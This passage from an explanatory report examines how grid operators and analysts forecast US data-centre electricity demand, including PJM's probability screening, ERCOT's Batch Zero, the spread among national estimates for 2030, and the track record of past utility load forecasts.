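In the forecast it sent to PJM, the utility counts expansions of existing data centres and formal applications for new service at 100%, and customers who have asked only for a feasibility study at 50%. The study requires a non-refundable fee, while a formal application requires a deposit large enough to cover the estimated engineering costs.

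PSE&G served 39 data centres in 2025, with a combined summer peak of 394 MW. It expected 2,135 MW by 2028, of which 765 MW came from feasibility requests. PJM classed those requests as non-firm, so it counted them as zero for 2028. PSE&G had also left out of its forecast 5,600 MW of earlier-stage interest, from 19 capacity reviews and 31 sites that were potential leads.

The forecast grew quickly even with this screening. In autumn 2024, PSE&G (2024) expected 1,196 MW of data-centre demand in 2030, using likelihoods of 95% for new data centres and 40% for feasibility requests. A year later it expected 2,910 MW. If nothing else in the method changed, the later forecast's higher likelihoods explain only about 110 MW of the 1,714 MW increase, and more and larger requests explain the rest. Scoring can filter out weak projects, but the forecast will still rise and fall with the number of developers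 who apply.

### How ERCOT sorts them

Texas had a much larger queue and chose a different method. On June 18, 2026, regulators approved Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies a group of large customers together to see how much power the grid can deliver to them. The rule took effect on July 11, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026).

ERCOT divides applicants by how far their projects have progressed. Many projects that have completed studies or already appear in approved transmission plans will enter the batch as "base load", without being studied again (ERCOT, 2026). Other projects that meet the criteria go into the study, which allocates the available grid capacity among them. The remaining applicants have to wait for a later batch.

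To produce a total for its forecast, PJM mostly reduces the demand it counts from uncertain projects by a percentage. ERCOT's Batch Zero instead accepts a project for study or leaves it out, and determines which customers get a connection and what transmission they need. ERCOT does apply percentage discounts in its forecasts. In 2025 it assumed that new data centres would start about six months late and draw roughly half of the power they had requested.

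Batch Zero soon fell behind schedule. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit all data centres before approving their connections. ERCOT then announced that it would miss its August 7 deadline for classifying the applicants (Soos 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). In September it was still using a questionnaire to verify which projects were eligible. Under the June timetable, the final transmission plan for the batch was due in autumn 2027.

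### Three requests and four possible outcomes

All of these methods have to deal with the fact that a data centre either opens or does not. Suppose a utility has three requests that total 2,500 MW. The first, for 500 MW, is certain to go ahead. The second, for 800 MW, has a 50% chance, and the third, for 1,200 MW, has a 10% chance. At 70% utilisation, the expected demand is:

0.7 × (500 × 1 + 800 × 0.5 + 1,200 × 0.1) = 0.7 × 1,020 = 714 MW

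If the second and third decisions are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

| Projects that go ahead | Probability | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 350 MW |
| 500 MW and 800 MW | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 910 MW |
| 500 MW and 1,200 MW | 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% | 1,190 MW |
| All three | 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% | 1,750 MW |

The 714 MW figure is the average of the four outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It includes half of a data centre that will be built either completely or not at all, so demand will not be 714 MW once the projects are complete. A utility that builds for 714 MW has a 45% chance of building twice what it needs and a 55% chance of being at least 196 MW short.

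Including only the most likely projects does not solve the problem. In *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026) describe this screening as a threshold, where planners include every project at or above a chosen probability and exclude the rest. With a 50% threshold, the utility plans for 910 MW. If it lowers its estimate for the second project from 50% to 49%, the plan drops to 350 MW, although almost nothing about the project has changed.

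PJM's rules would give 350 MW for the years before 2030, since only the first project is firm. From 2030, the rules would apply the default probability of 50% to the other two projects, giving 0.7 × (500 + 2,000 × 0.5) = 1,050 MW before any scaling to national projections. This is 336 MW above the expected demand because 50% is far too high for the third project. The default would be about right for a group of requests if half of them went ahead.

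Averages work better for a large region, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. In this example, the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 377 MW, or 53% of expected demand. If 25 utilities each had the same three requests, the expected total would be about 17.9 GW and the standard deviation 1.9 GW, or 11%. PJM can therefore trust its regional total more than a utility can trust the forecast for one substation.

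This only holds if the projects are independent. Dong and colleagues assume they are and leave linked projects for later work, but a fall in AI investment or a shortage of chips would delay many data centres at once. Suppose that the 1,200 MW project goes ahead only if the 800 MW one does. The chance that the utility has to supply 1,750 MW then doubles to 10%. If the two requests are duplicates from one developer, who will build at most one of them, that chance falls to zero. The average is 714 MW whether the projects are independent, linked or duplicates, so a planner cannot tell from the average alone which is the case.

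### Does strict screening hide real demand?

Some analysts think PJM's lower near-term forecast understates future demand. Jefferies, an investment bank, attributed the January revision to delays rather than weaker demand. It expected PJM to remain short of capacity in its next two auctions, with prices at the cap of about $530 per megawatt-day, even if PJM bought another 10 GW separately.

Developers can also build faster than the grid can respond. Dong and colleagues warn that if planners leave out less mature projects, the grid may be unprepared when those projects go ahead. PJM would have counted a data centre without a contract in late 2025 as zero, though its developer could in principle finish it by 2028. But the site would also need a substation and transformers, which can take two to three years to arrive, so most data centres that will open by 2028 probably already had agreements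 in late 2025. Counting projects without contracts as zero is harder to defend for 2029, four years after PJM did its screening.

Consumer advocates object that the screening is too loose. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), a state agency that represents residential customers, complained that utilities used widely varying standards to decide which projects to submit and that their combined requests far exceeded recent national forecasts. PJM's board defended its approach in December 2025, pointing out that it requires firm commitments for the near term and discounts later projects for their uncertainty (PJM, 2025).

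Events in 2026 have mostly supported the advocates. A construction commitment and a deposit were evidently not enough to make a project certain. PJM had counted every ComEd project as firm in its January forecast. By August, ComEd's list of planned data centres had shrunk, and PJM cut its forecast for the zone by 1.3 GW in 2031 and 3.3 GW in 2034, Utility Dive reported. The 2031 cut reversed about a third of the increase PJM had made in January.

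Other utilities also lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 MW of new capacity for data centres in a special purchase outside its regular auctions. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after the utilities' revisions, Jefferies analysts thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW. If PJM's January screening had left out a lot of real demand, one would expect the utilities to have raised their forecasts. The reductions may still include many projects that will open later. Stover and Patria note that developers may delay excess projects, move them to another region, supply them with their own power plants or cancel them.

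In November 2026, state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They argued that holding the auction as planned could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*. The dispute is partly about who should pay for the capacity. Leaving data centres out of the forecast would keep their cost out of other customers' bills, but it would underestimate demand because some are already under construction.

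### Is 70% the right utilisation?

PJM's 70% is the ratio of peak demand to contracted capacity, while Dominion's 82% is the ratio of average to peak demand. A data centre with a 300 MW contract that matched both figures would peak at 210 MW and average about 172 MW.

Developers contract for more capacity than they use because they want room to add servers, keep spare equipment in case something fails, and rarely run every server at full power at the same time. Several utilities in PJM, including the four owned by Exelon, assume that data centres will use about 70% of contracted capacity, but some of them may have adopted PJM's default, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ODEC's 73% is better evidence because it comes with data. PSE&G based its 75% on what its customers said they would need, and PJM replaced it with 70%. The Texas discount, which cuts requested capacity to roughly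 half, suggests that the true figure could be much lower, although requested capacity in Texas may not be comparable with contracted capacity in PJM.

AI could raise the utilisation figure. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, report that training runs keep thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, with chip utilisation often approaching 80%. Inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) rises and falls with the time of day and day of the week. A site's draw relative to its contract also depends on cooling and on how much spare capacity the owner has reserved, so it can differ from chip utilisation. Even so, a utilisation figure from older data centres may not suit a campus built for training.

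An error in PJM's assumption that data centres draw 70% of their contracted capacity would be more serious than a wrong guess about one project. A utility that overestimates one data centre's chance of opening may underestimate another's, but if AI data centres as a group draw 80%, PJM's forecast is too low at nearly every site. On 40 GW of contracted capacity, the difference is 4 GW, almost as much as the whole cut to the 2028 forecast. The discount also helps local grids less than it helps the region, because the lines and substation that serve a data centre must be able to deliver all its contracted power, even if it usually draws 70%.

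PJM has more information for its 2027 forecast. In May 2026 it compared its earlier data-centre forecasts with operating data, and Mooney (2026) noted in *Inputs and Modeling* that in July it was refining its assumptions about ramps and utilisation. Stover and Patria plan to replace the single percentage with hourly demand profiles for each zone and type of computing, which can change over time. They had scheduled their final results for October 14, but their work was still on the agenda for PJM's November 24 forecasting meeting.

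## National estimates of data-centre demand, and why they differ

Estimates of how much electricity American data centres will use in 2030 run from about 390 TWh to more than 840 TWh, and published estimates in gigawatts vary just as widely. Forecasters add up utilities' forecasts, count the sites that developers are building or have announced, or count the computer chips that manufacturers expect to sell. Much of the disagreement disappears once the figures are converted to the same unit.

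### Adding up utility forecasts

The organisations that plan each part of the US grid file their demand forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission every year. Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, published since 2023, combine these forecasts into a national total. The latest edition, from November 2025, puts growth in peak demand by 2030 at 166 GW. Wilson and colleagues attribute about 90 GW of this to data centres, 30 GW to factories, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else, including electric cars and heating. Many utilities do not separate these groups, so the split rests partly on judgement.

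Utilities know their applicants better than outsiders do. AEP had 190 GW of requests in its queue in autumn 2025 (S&P Global, 2025), but it counted only the 24 GW of new demand by 2030 that customers had committed to, including 18 GW from data centres. A national total of their forecasts still contains any mistakes that utilities have in common. Two utilities may count the same campus, and only a few allow for a shortage of power stations or lines. Some also seem to assume that new customers run almost without pause. Wilson and colleagues calculate that average demand from the new customers would be 96% of their peak, compared with the 82% that Dominion reported for its data centres.

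They compared the 90 GW with two outside figures and concluded that utilities had overstated data-centre growth by roughly 25 GW. Cleanview, a firm that tracks projects, listed about 60 GW of data centres due to open by 2029, and the investment bank TD Cowen projected 65 GW of new demand by 2030, based on expected chip shipments. The TD Cowen projection dates from May 2024, though, and several other forecasters have since raised theirs substantially.

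### Counting sites

The research firm BloombergNEF tracks individual projects and estimates how much of the announced capacity will open, and when. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives a July forecast of 118 GW of installed capacity in 2030, up from 47 GW at the end of 2025.

A list of sites is concrete, but developers change their plans. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and expanded it to 5 GW in 2026, adding 3 GW to the national pipeline. Other projects may shrink or never open. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data centre were behind 52 of the 100 largest American projects, with a combined 87 GW.

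The time a project takes also limits how much data-centre capacity can open by 2030. BloombergNEF estimates that projects take 5.3 years for the four biggest cloud companies (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) and 8.4 years for everyone else. Construction takes two to three years of that, and preparation takes the rest. A developer who started in mid-2026 and took 8.4 years would open at the end of 2034, so most of the capacity in a 2030 forecast must come from projects that are already well advanced.

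EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) also counts sites, combining state figures for data centres in operation, under construction and announced into low, medium and high scenarios. Data centres now use 4% to 5% of US electricity, and in these scenarios they use 9% to 17% in 2030.

S&P Global forecasts data-centre demand in both energy and power. Its *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts that consumption will rise from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030. *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives a later forecast, from April, in which demand on the grid grows from 64 GW at the end of 2025 to 183 GW in 2030.

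### Counting chips

A chip count starts from equipment. Suppose that American data centres hold 10 million accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and that each draws 1 kW at full power. The processors, memory and fans in the same servers might add half as much again, and cooling and electrical losses another 20%:

10 million × 1 kW × 1.5 × 1.2 = 18 GW

If the servers draw 70% of their maximum on average, demand is 12.6 GW, or about 110 TWh a year.

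Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, made a detailed version of this calculation at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with support from the Department of Energy. Their central estimate is 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. They use sales data from the market research firm IDC, which expects accelerator shipments to rise from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, and they assume that an accelerator lasts five years. If shipments rise in a straight line, the chips in use in 2030 are those shipped since 2026:

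11 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 19 = 75 million

With the round numbers above, 75 million accelerators would draw 135 GW at full power and 95 GW at 70%. But AI servers and their cooling account for only about 46 GW of average demand in the Berkeley estimate, mainly because Smith and colleagues assume that the servers do much less work. They calculate the average for each type of server as:

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

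A server with a maximum power of 10 kW might draw 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. If it trains models and is busy 80% of the time, it averages 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 kW. If it answers users' requests, Smith and colleagues assume it is busy 20% of the time, because the owner needs enough servers for the busiest hour of the day. Its average then falls to 3.2 kW. They expect answering requests to take about 80% of the power that AI servers use in 2030.

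Smith and colleagues' estimate of demand in 2030 depends less on the number of chips than on how heavily they are used. Cutting shipments by 15% lowered the estimate to 578 TWh, and shortening the life of an accelerator by a year lowered it to 590 TWh. Raising both the idle power and the utilisation of servers that answer requests from 20% to 30% increased it to 782 TWh. Combining all the low assumptions gave 521 TWh, and combining all the high ones gave 843 TWh.

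The evidence for these assumptions is thin. The previous report assumed 40% utilisation for these servers, and the new one halved that on the advice of industry experts, without measurements. Some of those experts thought idle power could reach 50% of the maximum in commercial use, while a designer at a chip company confirmed the 20% figure.

### The estimates in one unit

Data centres that use 728 TWh a year draw an average of 83 GW (728 TWh divided by 8,760 hours). A capacity figure for the same data centres is larger, because it is the most power they could draw.

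| Estimate | Method | Published figure for 2030 | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | Chips | 649 TWh (521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Sites | 9–17% of US electricity, about 390–800 TWh | 45–91 GW |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Sites | 118 GW installed | 71–75 GW |
| S&P Global, about January 2026 | Market tracking | 728 TWh | 83 GW |
| S&P Global, April 2026 | Market tracking | 183 GW of grid demand | about 119 GW |

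BloombergNEF's average follows from its estimate that data centres will use around 12% of US electricity in 2030, reported in Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). National totals for that year range from about 5,200 TWh, the S&P figure in Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026), to the 5,500 TWh used in the Berkeley estimate. Smith and colleagues convert their 649 TWh into 148 GW of grid connections by assuming that data centres use half of their connection on average. The 118 GW and the 148 GW therefore represent almost the same amount of electricity.

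S&P's figure of 183 GW is 109 GW higher than Berkeley's 74 GW, partly because S&P's measures capacity and Berkeley's measures average use. In 2025, S&P's average power was about 65% of its year-end grid demand. At the same ratio, 183 GW corresponds to an average of 119 GW, which reduces the gap to 45 GW, so the difference in measures accounts for about three-fifths of the original gap.

The remaining gap is real, because an average of 119 GW would come to about 1,040 TWh a year in the US alone, roughly what the IEA expects for the whole world. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, the IEA projects that global data-centre consumption will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's newest figure, from its November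 outlook, is about 1,000 TWh.

Forecasters disagree even about how much electricity American data centres use today. S&P's estimate of 366 TWh for 2025 is more than 50% higher than the Berkeley estimate of about 234 TWh. S&P includes cryptocurrency mines, while Smith and colleagues leave them out of the Berkeley estimate. But the EIA estimated in 2024 that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, or at most about 90 TWh, which is less than the gap between the two estimates. Planners care more about the increase, and the two forecasts of that are closer. S&P expects an increase of 362 TWh by 2030, and Berkeley expects 415 TWh.

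The increase of 415 TWh in annual demand is equivalent to an average load of 47 GW. If the ratio of peak to average demand is the same as at Dominion's data centres, peak demand would rise by about 58 GW. That is close to the benchmarks Wilson and colleagues used and more than 30 GW below the utilities' 90 GW. BloombergNEF forecasts 71 GW of additional capacity, which would mean a smaller rise in peak demand, since data centres seldom use all their capacity. Only two estimates exceed the utilities' total: the April S&P forecast of 119 GW of growth and a Bank of America estimate of roughly 125 GW, reported in July by Utility Dive (2026).

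Data centres' share of consumption also depends on how fast the rest of the economy's electricity use grows. The Berkeley estimate of 649 TWh is 11.8% of US consumption if the utilities' forecasts for the whole country are right. If total consumption grows by only 2% a year, as the IEA expects, 649 TWh is about 14%.

### Chip supply

In a July 2025 report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental law group, the consultancy London Economics compared demand forecasts with chip production. According to Utility Dive, the firm concluded that meeting projections for American data centres in 2030 would take 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called unrealistic.

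A year later, BloombergNEF found the opposite. It converted a forecast of AI chip sales into data-centre capacity and got 207 GW in the US by 2033, 63 GW more than the capacity it estimated by counting sites. The difference for 2030 is 42 GW. BloombergNEF concludes that power will be a tighter limit than chip supply, but the gap may also arise because buyers order fewer chips than the sales forecast assumes, replace old ones sooner or install more of them abroad.

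Chip forecasts are unstable. IDC has cut its forecast of 2030 accelerator shipments by as much as half since the Berkeley team's previous report, but raised its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. A forecaster who updated the number of chips but kept the old power per chip would badly underestimate demand. Smith and colleagues warn that the data are most uncertain beyond the six months to two years for which customers have placed orders. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to hold back production until at least the end of 2027.

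### Efficiency and the demand for computing

The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, which would cut its electricity use sharply if people did the same things with it each year. But consumption in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while the main model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue.

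More people are using AI, and for heavier work, which offsets the efficiency gains. Generating video, or having a model reason at length or carry out a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' electricity use.

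Economists call this a rebound effect. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found new uses for cheaper power. Whether efficiency raises or lowers total use depends on how strongly demand responds to lower cost. If the electricity needed for a task falls to a tenth and people run five times as many tasks, total electricity use halves. If they run twenty times as many, it doubles.

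The evidence so far favours the rebound, and the scarcity of chips is a reason to expect it to last for a few years. A company that halves the computing needed for one service can use the freed chips for another, so the data centre draws about as much power as before. That would change if companies had more chips than profitable work for them. Smith and colleagues find that growth in computing more than cancels the gains from better hardware through 2030, but their model takes chip purchases as given, so it cannot test what would happen if efficient software led companies to buy fewer chips.

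### Grid connections and on-site power

BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data-centre demand in one year. Five years at that pace would add 50 GW by 2030. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 GW of gas generators may also be running on data-centre sites by then, mostly in the US. Together these would allow growth of 65 to 77 GW, a range that includes BloombergNEF's 71 GW but is below the utilities' 90 GW and the 119 GW in S&P's April forecast. The grid could connect data centres faster, as S&P's count implies that demand grew by about 13 GW in 2025.

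After 2030, developers would depend even more on their own power plants. BloombergNEF expects 194 GW of data centres in 2035, 147 GW more than in 2025. If the grid connects 10 GW a year, that leaves about 48 GW for on-site gas. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas, but only 56% of that has a target date. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, about one-fifth of the on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building.

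On-site generation also affects what a forecast should count. Chip counts include every data centre, whatever its power source, while S&P's forecast covers only power from the grid. A campus with its own plant needs no new power station from the utility, at least at first, but many developers intend to rely on on-site plants only until they can connect to the grid. Charley Daitch, chief executive of Rowan Digital Infrastructure, told S&P Global that his company's gas plants would run very infrequently once the grid connection arrived. Planners who leave such a campus out of their forecast may have to supply all its power a few years later.

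On-site generation could also make up for capacity that utilities do not plan to build. Wilden (2026), in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, reported that Bank of America analysts expect data-centre demand to outpace planned utility additions by more than 100 GW through 2030 and think developers will turn to on-site gas and batteries.

### Finance and local opposition

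The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and in April the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. It noted that companies could no longer pay for data centres out of their own funds, so construction now depends on lenders and shareholders, and on what they expect AI to earn. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, after EPRI, Berkeley, S&P and BloombergNEF had all made their forecasts.

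A lasting market fall would probably hurt the newer developers most, since they have no cloud business to pay for construction. BloombergNEF expects companies other than the four biggest cloud providers to own 138 GW of the 194 GW in 2035. Projects already under construction are more likely to continue, so a shortage of money would reduce demand in 2030 more than in 2027. The IEA raised its global figure slightly in November, but it had probably done most of the modelling before the market turned.

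Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, whose figures S&P Global cites. That figure does not separate cancelled projects from delayed ones. A developer who loses a site may move to another county or state, which changes the local forecast but not the national one. A state-wide ban, or a rule that made data centres pay much more for power, could reduce national demand. In April 2026, governors from both parties in the Midwest and mid-Atlantic urged PJM to help protect other customers from data-centre costs.

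### How the estimates have moved

| Forecast | Earlier figures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, five-year growth in US peak demand (Wilson and colleagues) | 24 GW (2022), 38 GW (2023), 64 GW (2024) | 166 GW (2025) |
| BloombergNEF, US data-centre capacity in 2035 | 78 GW (spring 2025), 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) |
| S&P Global, US data-centre grid demand in 2030 | 117 GW (June 2025) | 183 GW (April 2026) |
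| IEA, world data-centre consumption in 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025), 950 TWh (April 2026) | about 1,000 TWh (November 2026) |

The 2024 figure for utilities is uncertain. RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises* reported growth of 128 GW by 2029, twice the number that Grid Strategies now shows for that year. The earlier total may have included updates that utilities announced after filing their forecasts. If so, the forecast rose about 30% in 2025, and most of the increase had come a year earlier.

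Forecasts based on developers' plans have risen fastest. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 figure by 36% in December 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, and less than eight months later raised it by another 83%, mainly because developers had announced 101 GW of new projects in between. EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than in its previous scenarios. Forecasts based on equipment have changed much less. The IEA's global figure has risen about 6% since *Energy demand from AI* in 2025, and the Berkeley estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range the laboratory published in 2024. But the IEA's 2025 figure for the US in 2030, about 430 TWh, was a third below Berkeley's for the same year. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments.

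Repeated upward revisions can overshoot, as forecasts of the internet's electricity use did in 1999. So far, though, the site trackers' short-term forecasts have been too low. Capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast. The largest miss was in Texas, where BloombergNEF had forecast 7.4 GW and counted 8.9 GW. S&P had forecast 58 GW for the same date and counted 64 GW. Each firm checked its forecast against its own count. The Berkeley team, by contrast, lowered its estimates for past years, partly because IDC had reduced its figures for chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. Utilities in PJM also cut their forecasts in the summer of 2026, a few weeks after BloombergNEF had raised its own.

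Electricity sales in 2026 will provide an early test of these estimates. In the Berkeley central case, data-centre use grows by 29% in 2026, or about 68 TWh. The EIA's October forecast of 2.2% growth in all US electricity use amounts to roughly 90 TWh, so data centres would have to account for about three-quarters of it. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes only about half of US growth over the rest of the decade to them. Enerdata reports that the EIA also expects growth in the commercial sector, which includes data centres, to slow from 3.7% in 2026 to 2.8% in 2027. That slowdown is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley estimate, in which data-centre use grows by about a fifth every year until 2030.

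## How accurate past forecasts have been

Electricity sales in 2026 will test only the first year or so of forecasts that run to 2030 and beyond. Older forecasts allow a longer test, because analysts can compare them with ten or twenty years of actual use. They usually measure the error as a share of what happened:

error = (forecast − actual) ÷ actual

A small error in the forecast growth rate becomes a large error in forecast demand over time because growth compounds. Suppose a utility forecasts growth of 7% a year and demand grows by 2%. After one year the forecast is about 5% too high, which a cool summer could explain. After ten years, forecast demand is 1.07^10 = 1.97 times the starting level and actual demand is 1.02^10 = 1.22 times, so the forecast is 1.97 ÷ 1.22 − 1 = 61% too high.

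In the 1950s, the United Nations forecast that the world would use 5,000 TWh of electricity in 1975 and 19,000 TWh in 2000, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The 1975 figure was 7% too low, and the 2000 figure was almost 49% too high. The UN had expected growth to slow to about 5.5% a year after 1975, but it fell to about 3.5%.

### The NERC fan

In 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, began publishing an annual national total of utilities' ten-year forecasts. Plotted together, the forecasts look like a fan, because each one starts a year later than the one before and rises less steeply. The 1975 rate below comes from *Regional Differences Affecting Technology Choices for the 1990s*, a chapter of a report for Congress, and the others come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief by the National Renewable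 Energy Laboratory.

| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Growth after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 6.9% | 95% |
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 58% |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1987 | 2.1% | 23% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 21% |

Electricity demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study of nuclear power by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. At 2.6%, the 1975 forecast would have been about 50% too high after ten years. The chapter reports that most utilities in the early 1970s extended the past trend without considering the economy or the price of electricity. The slowdown helped cause the cancellation of more than 100 nuclear units by 1983.

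*The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) examined whether utilities could have foreseen the slowdown in demand growth by comparing NERC's forecasts with those of simple models that used well-established techniques. In a test of this kind, the model is given only the data that existed when the original forecast was made, in 1976 for example. If the model also predicts too much growth, the slowdown was hard to foresee, but if it does much better, utilities missed something they could have known. Nelson, Peck and Uhler considered their answers only partial.

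National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical report on the forecasts of 1974 to 1983, used the same approach. It suggested that the economy had slowed unexpectedly and that utilities had misjudged the effect of price, perhaps because they expected high prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back.

In the 1960s, electricity use grew about twice as fast as the economy. A forecaster who expected economic growth of 3.5% and assumed the same ratio would have predicted 7% growth in electricity use. But in the 1970s electricity use grew only about as fast as the economy, so the forecast would have been about twice the actual rate even if the economy had grown as expected.

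The effect of price on demand depends on the elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. Electricity prices rose about 4% a year faster than inflation between 1970 and 1982, which compounds to 48% over ten years. If the elasticity is −0.5, customers will use 18% less than they would have if prices had only kept up with inflation. A forecast that uses the right elasticity but assumes prices will only keep up with inflation will be 22% too high. A forecast that gets prices right but assumes an elasticity of −0.1 will be 17% too high. These errors are so similar that it is hard to tell from demand figures alone which mistake utilities made.

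Evidence from the Pacific Northwest suggests that forecasts were wrong mainly because their inputs were wrong. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans power supply for four states, ran its models with the actual economic and fuel-price figures for 1981 to 1994. The average error was 0.01%, and the largest in any year was 1.6%, in the recession of 1983. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so the 1.6% is more useful. It is still far smaller than the errors utilities made when they also had to predict the economy.

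### Twelve utilities in the West

*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, covers a later period. It compares forecasts from the resource plans that twelve large western utilities filed between 2003 and 2007 with actual energy use and peak demand up to 2014. The utilities served about a third of customers in the western grid. The sample leaves out California's three big investor-owned utilities, which plan under different rules.

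Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated the growth in energy use. On a simple average, they expected 1.6% a year, and actual growth was about zero. Eleven utilities also forecast peak demand, and eight of those overestimated its growth. The table shows annual growth for eight of the utilities.

| Utility | Energy: forecast | Energy: actual | Peak: forecast | Peak: actual | Total energy error |
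|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Avista | 1.7% | −0.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Nevada Power | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.4% | −0.1% | 13% |
| Sierra Pacific | 1.4% | −0.9% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 12% |
| Public Service Company of Colorado | 1.8% | −0.4% | 2.1% | −0.5% | 6% |
| Los Angeles | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 6% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6% |
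| NorthWestern | 0.6% | 1.2% | none | 4.1% | −2% |

Sierra Pacific's energy sales fell on average each year while its peak demand grew twice as fast as forecast, so a utility can have too much of one kind of plant and too little of another. The peak figures are less reliable than the energy figures because Carvallo and colleagues could not correct them for weather, and 2014 was a warm year.

The last column shows the total error over all years as a share of total use. For the twelve utilities together it is 7.5%, which understates how far off the forecasts were by the end. For example, if a forecast grows 1.6% a year for eight years and demand stays flat, the average error is 7.5%, but the error in the eighth year is 13.5%.

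The recession that began in 2008 caused much of the error, but the utilities kept forecasting a recovery after it had started. Avista's 2005 plan forecast that energy use would grow 2.35% a year to 2014. Its 2007 plan forecast annual growth of 2.60%, its 2009 plan 1.78%, and its 2011 plan 1.62%. Use fell over each of these forecast periods, by 1.1% a year after 2011. The 2009 plan had assumed that the recession would end by 2011.

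Nine of the twelve utilities also published a low-growth scenario for energy, and actual growth was below it in seven cases. Public Service Company of Colorado forecast growth of 1.6% to 2.0% a year, but its sales shrank by 0.4% a year.

More complex models were slightly more accurate, but the link was weak. Utilities with a larger share of industrial customers generally made larger errors. Those customers tell the utility when they plan to arrive or expand, but rarely when they are about to shut down, so forecasters hear mostly about increases in demand.

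By the time of their later plans, seven of the twelve utilities were buying economic forecasts from the same firm, IHS Global Insight. Errors from a shared source do not cancel in a regional total. One planner told Carvallo and colleagues that an outside firm had consistently overstated the local recovery. The planner suspected that utilities used outside forecasts to deflect criticism, because regulators trusted these more than the utilities' own.

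Carvallo and colleagues then compared the forecasts with what the utilities built or bought. Together the twelve utilities planned to add about 12 GW of capacity available at the peak and added about 11 GW. Between 2007 and 2014 they acquired more than 8 GW, while their combined peak demand grew by less than 1 GW. Retired plants account for about a third of the excess. State requirements for renewable energy may explain some of the rest, and some utilities may have wanted protection against a sudden rebound in demand.

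Carvallo and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts may matter less for procurement than people think. Their figures could also mean that the first forecast mattered a great deal and the later, lower ones hardly at all. Many of the utilities' plans included ways to delay or shrink projects if demand was lower than expected, but purchases generally followed the original plan.

### The internet and the coal pile

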